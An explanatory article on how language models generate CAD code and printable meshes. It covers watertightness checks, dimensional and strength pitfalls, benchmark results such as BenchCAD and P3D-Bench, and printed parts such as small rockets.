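The model can fill the gaps by guessing or by asking. According to *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026), most text-to-CAD systems assume the user's description is complete and fix the code only after something fails. The paper presents a system that looks for missing specifications and fills them in before writing any code.

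*Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 33 packages of instructions and programs for AI agents, including one that turns a hand sketch, photo or video frames into a CAD model with dimensions. Asking about every missing detail would take nearly as long as drawing the part, so the agent asks only for inputs that would change an engineering decision, such as the loads or the minimum wall thickness, and uses default values for the rest. This works best if the agent also lists those defaults so that the user can correct them.

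### Checking that the surface is closed

The slicer has to determine which side of the surface is inside the part, so the surface must be closed, with no gaps between triangles. The basic test is that every edge belongs to exactly two triangles.

A cube is the simplest case. It has 8 corners, and each of its 6 square faces splits into 2 triangles, which makes 12. Twelve triangles have 36 sides in total, and each edge joins two of these sides, so there are 18 edges: the cube's own 12 and a diagonal across each face. The corners, edges and triangles satisfy Euler's formula,

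8 − 18 + 12 = 2.

Removing one triangle leaves a gap in the surface. The sum becomes 8 − 18 + 11 = 1, and three edges each belong to only one triangle.

The sum does not have to be 2 for a valid solid, though. The bracket has 20 corners, 60 edges and 40 triangles, and 20 − 60 + 40 = 0, because a hole through a solid lowers the sum by 2. A cube without its top and bottom faces also gives 8 − 16 + 8 = 0, but its surface is open at both ends. The edge test tells the two apart because eight of the open cube's edges belong to only one triangle, so software needs to check the edges as well as the sum.

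It also has to check for edges shared by more than two triangles, as happens when two cubes touch along one edge, and for triangles that face the wrong way. Surfaces that pass through each other need a separate test, because every edge can belong to exactly two triangles even when one part of the mesh cuts through another.

### Closed surfaces that make bad parts

Flattening the cube into a plate 100 mm wide, 100 mm deep and 0.1 mm thick does not change the number of corners, edges or triangles. The plate still passes the closed-surface test, but a printer with a common 0.4 mm nozzle could not print it standing on edge, because the nozzle is wider than the plate is thick. If the plate were laid flat, it would be thinner than one typical layer.

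Errors in scale can go unnoticed just as easily. STL, a common mesh format, stores numbers without units, and slicers usually read them as millimetres. If the code gives the size of a 4 cm high bracket in centimetres, the printer makes it 4 mm high.

Making parts fit together is harder. A mesh replaces a circle with a polygon, so a coarse mesh makes a round hole too narrow. An eight-sided hole whose corners lie on a 10 mm circle is only 9.24 mm wide between opposite sides, so a 10 mm peg will not go in. With 64 sides the width is 9.99 mm, but the peg still needs clearance, because printers are not exact and two surfaces of identical size tend to jam. The right clearance depends on the printer and on whether the peg should turn freely or stay put.

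A wall can also be thick enough to print but too weak for its load. For a flat wall that bends under a load, strength varies roughly with the square of the thickness and stiffness with the cube. If the model estimates the thickness of the bracket's leg as 5 mm instead of 10 mm, the leg can carry about a quarter of the load and bends eight times as far under the same force.

The printer also needs something under each new layer. As a rule of thumb, surfaces that lean out more than about 45° from vertical need temporary supports. If the bracket stands on its base, the only difficulty is the top of the square hole, where the plastic has to bridge a 10 mm gap. However, printed plastic is often weakest between layers, and a force that bends the upright leg pulls its layers apart. Printing the bracket on its side puts the whole L in every layer and usually makes the corner stronger. The best orientation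 therefore depends on the load, which is not included in the mesh.

A rough underside matters little on a hidden bracket but could spoil a sliding part. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes such differences in purpose into account. It uses separate shapes to test overhangs, bridges, fine features and dimensional accuracy, and pairs each shape with a description of what the part is for.

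### Why engineers want an editable model

A mesh records a part's surface but not how it was designed. Widening a round hole in a mesh requires moving every vertex around it. In an editable CAD model, the hole's diameter is a number, and changing it rebuilds the part. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes the aim of code-based CAD as recovering the operations, constraints and dependencies that make a design editable. Engineers also need exact dimensions for drawings and machining, and CAD formats such as STEP can store a true cylinder, which a mesh only approximates with flat faces.

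Code isn't always easy to edit. The bracket program sets the thickness to 10 separately for the leg and the base, so a user who wants a thicker bracket has to find and change both numbers. A better program would define the thickness once and use it in both blocks. The two programs produce identical meshes, so an engineer can't tell them apart by checking the printed shape. The difference may not matter for a single phone stand, but an engineer who expects to revise a part several times would want the program that defines the thickness once.

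### How well models write CAD code

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 17,900 industrial parts in 106 families, including gears, springs and drills. In its main task, a model is shown a part from four directions and writes a program in CadQuery, a CAD library for Python. Scoring includes other measures besides overlap with the correct solid, which is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover. Overlap alone can be high even when a part is unusable. In the bracket example, a program that left out the hole would score 20,000/21,000, or 95%, even though a bolt couldn't go through the part.

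Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the February Deep Think runs on, scored 0.318 on the composite measure with reasoning switched on. Models typically got the outer shape about right but missed small features and misread design parameters. Zhang and colleagues write that the geometry looks right but fails when measured. Models also replaced the proper operations with simpler ones, for example by extruding a flat outline where the part needed a twist.

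Their editing test is relevant to Buehler's point about changing designs by conversation. Modern models nearly always managed simple edits, such as replacing one value, but had trouble with edits that combined several changes. When a picture of the desired result replaced the written instruction, every model's score fell almost to zero, because a picture shows the geometry without giving the numbers. Users who want an exact change to a part are therefore better off writing down the dimensions, even if they have drawn it.

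*P3D-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on three tasks, with 100 cases for each. In the first, the model creates a single part from a text description, which in one version includes the dimensions. In the second, it creates an object with several parts from one image. The third adds written descriptions of the whole object and its parts. The geometry score runs from 0 to 100 and averages several measures of how closely the surfaces and volumes match. The part score covers the shapes of the individual parts and whether the model produced the right number of them.

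| Model | Text with dimensions, geometry | Image, geometry | Image and text, geometry | Image and text, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 58.9 | 68.2 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 56.3 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.2 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 50.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 67.0 | 50.7 | 52.8 | 51.2 |
| Text2CAD (specialised) | 29.4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CADRILLE (specialised) | Not tested | 21.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
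| CAD-CODER (specialised) | Not tested | 7.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

The four general models score almost the same when the text gives the dimensions, and all of them score lower when they work from an image. The image task also includes objects with several parts and uses the 100 most complex cases, so missing dimensions can't explain the whole drop. In one respect the image task is easier than Google's demonstration, because the models get a clean computer rendering, while a Deep Think user might upload a rough sketch. The scoring also adjusts for overall size on the image tasks, so a model isn't penalized for making an object with the right shape at a tenth of the correct size.

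Models recognise objects better than they measure them. On the image task, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.65 for producing the right kind of object and 0.43 for matching its shape and proportions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the judge, which is a weakness, although its ratings closely followed those of people on a sample of 20 cases.

The results also confirm that a closed surface is weak evidence that a model's parts are right. On the task with both image and text, none of GPT-6 Astra's OpenSCAD meshes had open edges, yet its score for matching individual parts in that format was only 0.50, on a scale where 1 means every part has a match and none are left over. With CadQuery, 77% of its meshes had no open edges, but its part matching was slightly better. A user who relied on the mesh check would prefer the OpenSCAD files, even though they reproduced the parts slightly less well.

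Models can use feedback to fix some errors much more easily than others. On the image task, 17.7% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's first programs failed to run or gave invalid output. After at most two corrections based on the error messages, 1% still did. Yang and colleagues then let Gemini compare pictures of its OpenSCAD models with the original image and revise them up to ten times. It used nearly nine rounds on average, but its overall score rose only from 53.9 to 56.4. Pictures give less guidance than error messages because Gemini has to find the fault itself.

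Neither benchmark includes Deep Think. More computation might help it plan a complicated assembly, but reasoning cannot recover a thickness missing from the drawing.

### Specialised shape generators

The three specialised models in the table, which produce CAD programs, did far worse than the general ones. This is weak evidence against specialisation, because those three models are small and older. Text2CAD has 363 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Zhang and colleagues found closer results, with CAD specialists doing well on overlap but poorly on parts that need more than extruded outlines. Training a small model on *BenchCAD*'s own parts improved its results, but much less on families of parts it had not seen.

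Other specialised systems skip the code and generate a mesh directly from an image. They suit figurines and other organic shapes that are tedious to build from blocks and cylinders, but the user gets no dimensions to edit. They too have had trouble producing closed surfaces. In the sponsored interview *Inside TRIPO’s Development of AI Tools for 3D Printing* (Stevenson, 2026), the company Tripo lists watertight geometry among the problems its forthcoming version 3.5 addresses. Yang and colleagues did not test these mesh generators, so their scores can't show whether Tripo or a general language model makes better figurines.

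Language models can also produce shapes meant only for the screen. *Using Gemini 4 Neon to re-create my cameras in three.js* (Wuellner, 2026) describes eight film cameras and 53 lenses made of 1.4 million triangles. The three.js graphics library draws surfaces but has no built-in way to construct solids. Yang and colleagues note that its meshes are not guaranteed to be watertight, so even a camera model that looks convincing on screen might need repairs before printing.

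### Parts that people printed and used

A few projects have turned a design into a physical object. *TO-Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that revise a design, such as a phone stand or a beam, to suit a person's taste. The user asked for a more intricate, branching structure. One agent then added solid padding to the best design and meshed it for a slicer, and the team printed it. The print shows that the file worked, but not how much weight the structure can hold.

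Rockets are a much more demanding test. In *RocketSmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) had a language model run engineering software that checked flight stability and generated the parts for four high-powered, 3D-printed rockets. According to the altimeters, the rockets reached 80% of the system's predicted altitude. Pak and colleagues regard this as agreement between simulation and experiment, and it may be good enough for a first flight. But a 20% shortfall would matter if the rocket had to reach a particular height, and inspecting the mesh could not have revealed it.

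Chandrasekhar and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, learned from those flights to require that every important number in their library come from a program rather than from the language model's own arithmetic. Their rocket calculator agrees with stored results from OpenRocket, an established flight simulator, to within 4%. They caution that two programs can agree because they share assumptions, so this agreement does not replace a flight. They have not yet compared agents with and without the library, so it is unknown how many mistakes it prevents.

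By late 2026, this kind of work no longer required a special reasoning mode. *Design physical products with AI*, by earthtojake, offers a free toolkit that lets general coding agents, including Gemini, produce STEP files and printable meshes and check whether a part can be manufactured. A user can then edit the design, reprint it and test the new part under its intended load.
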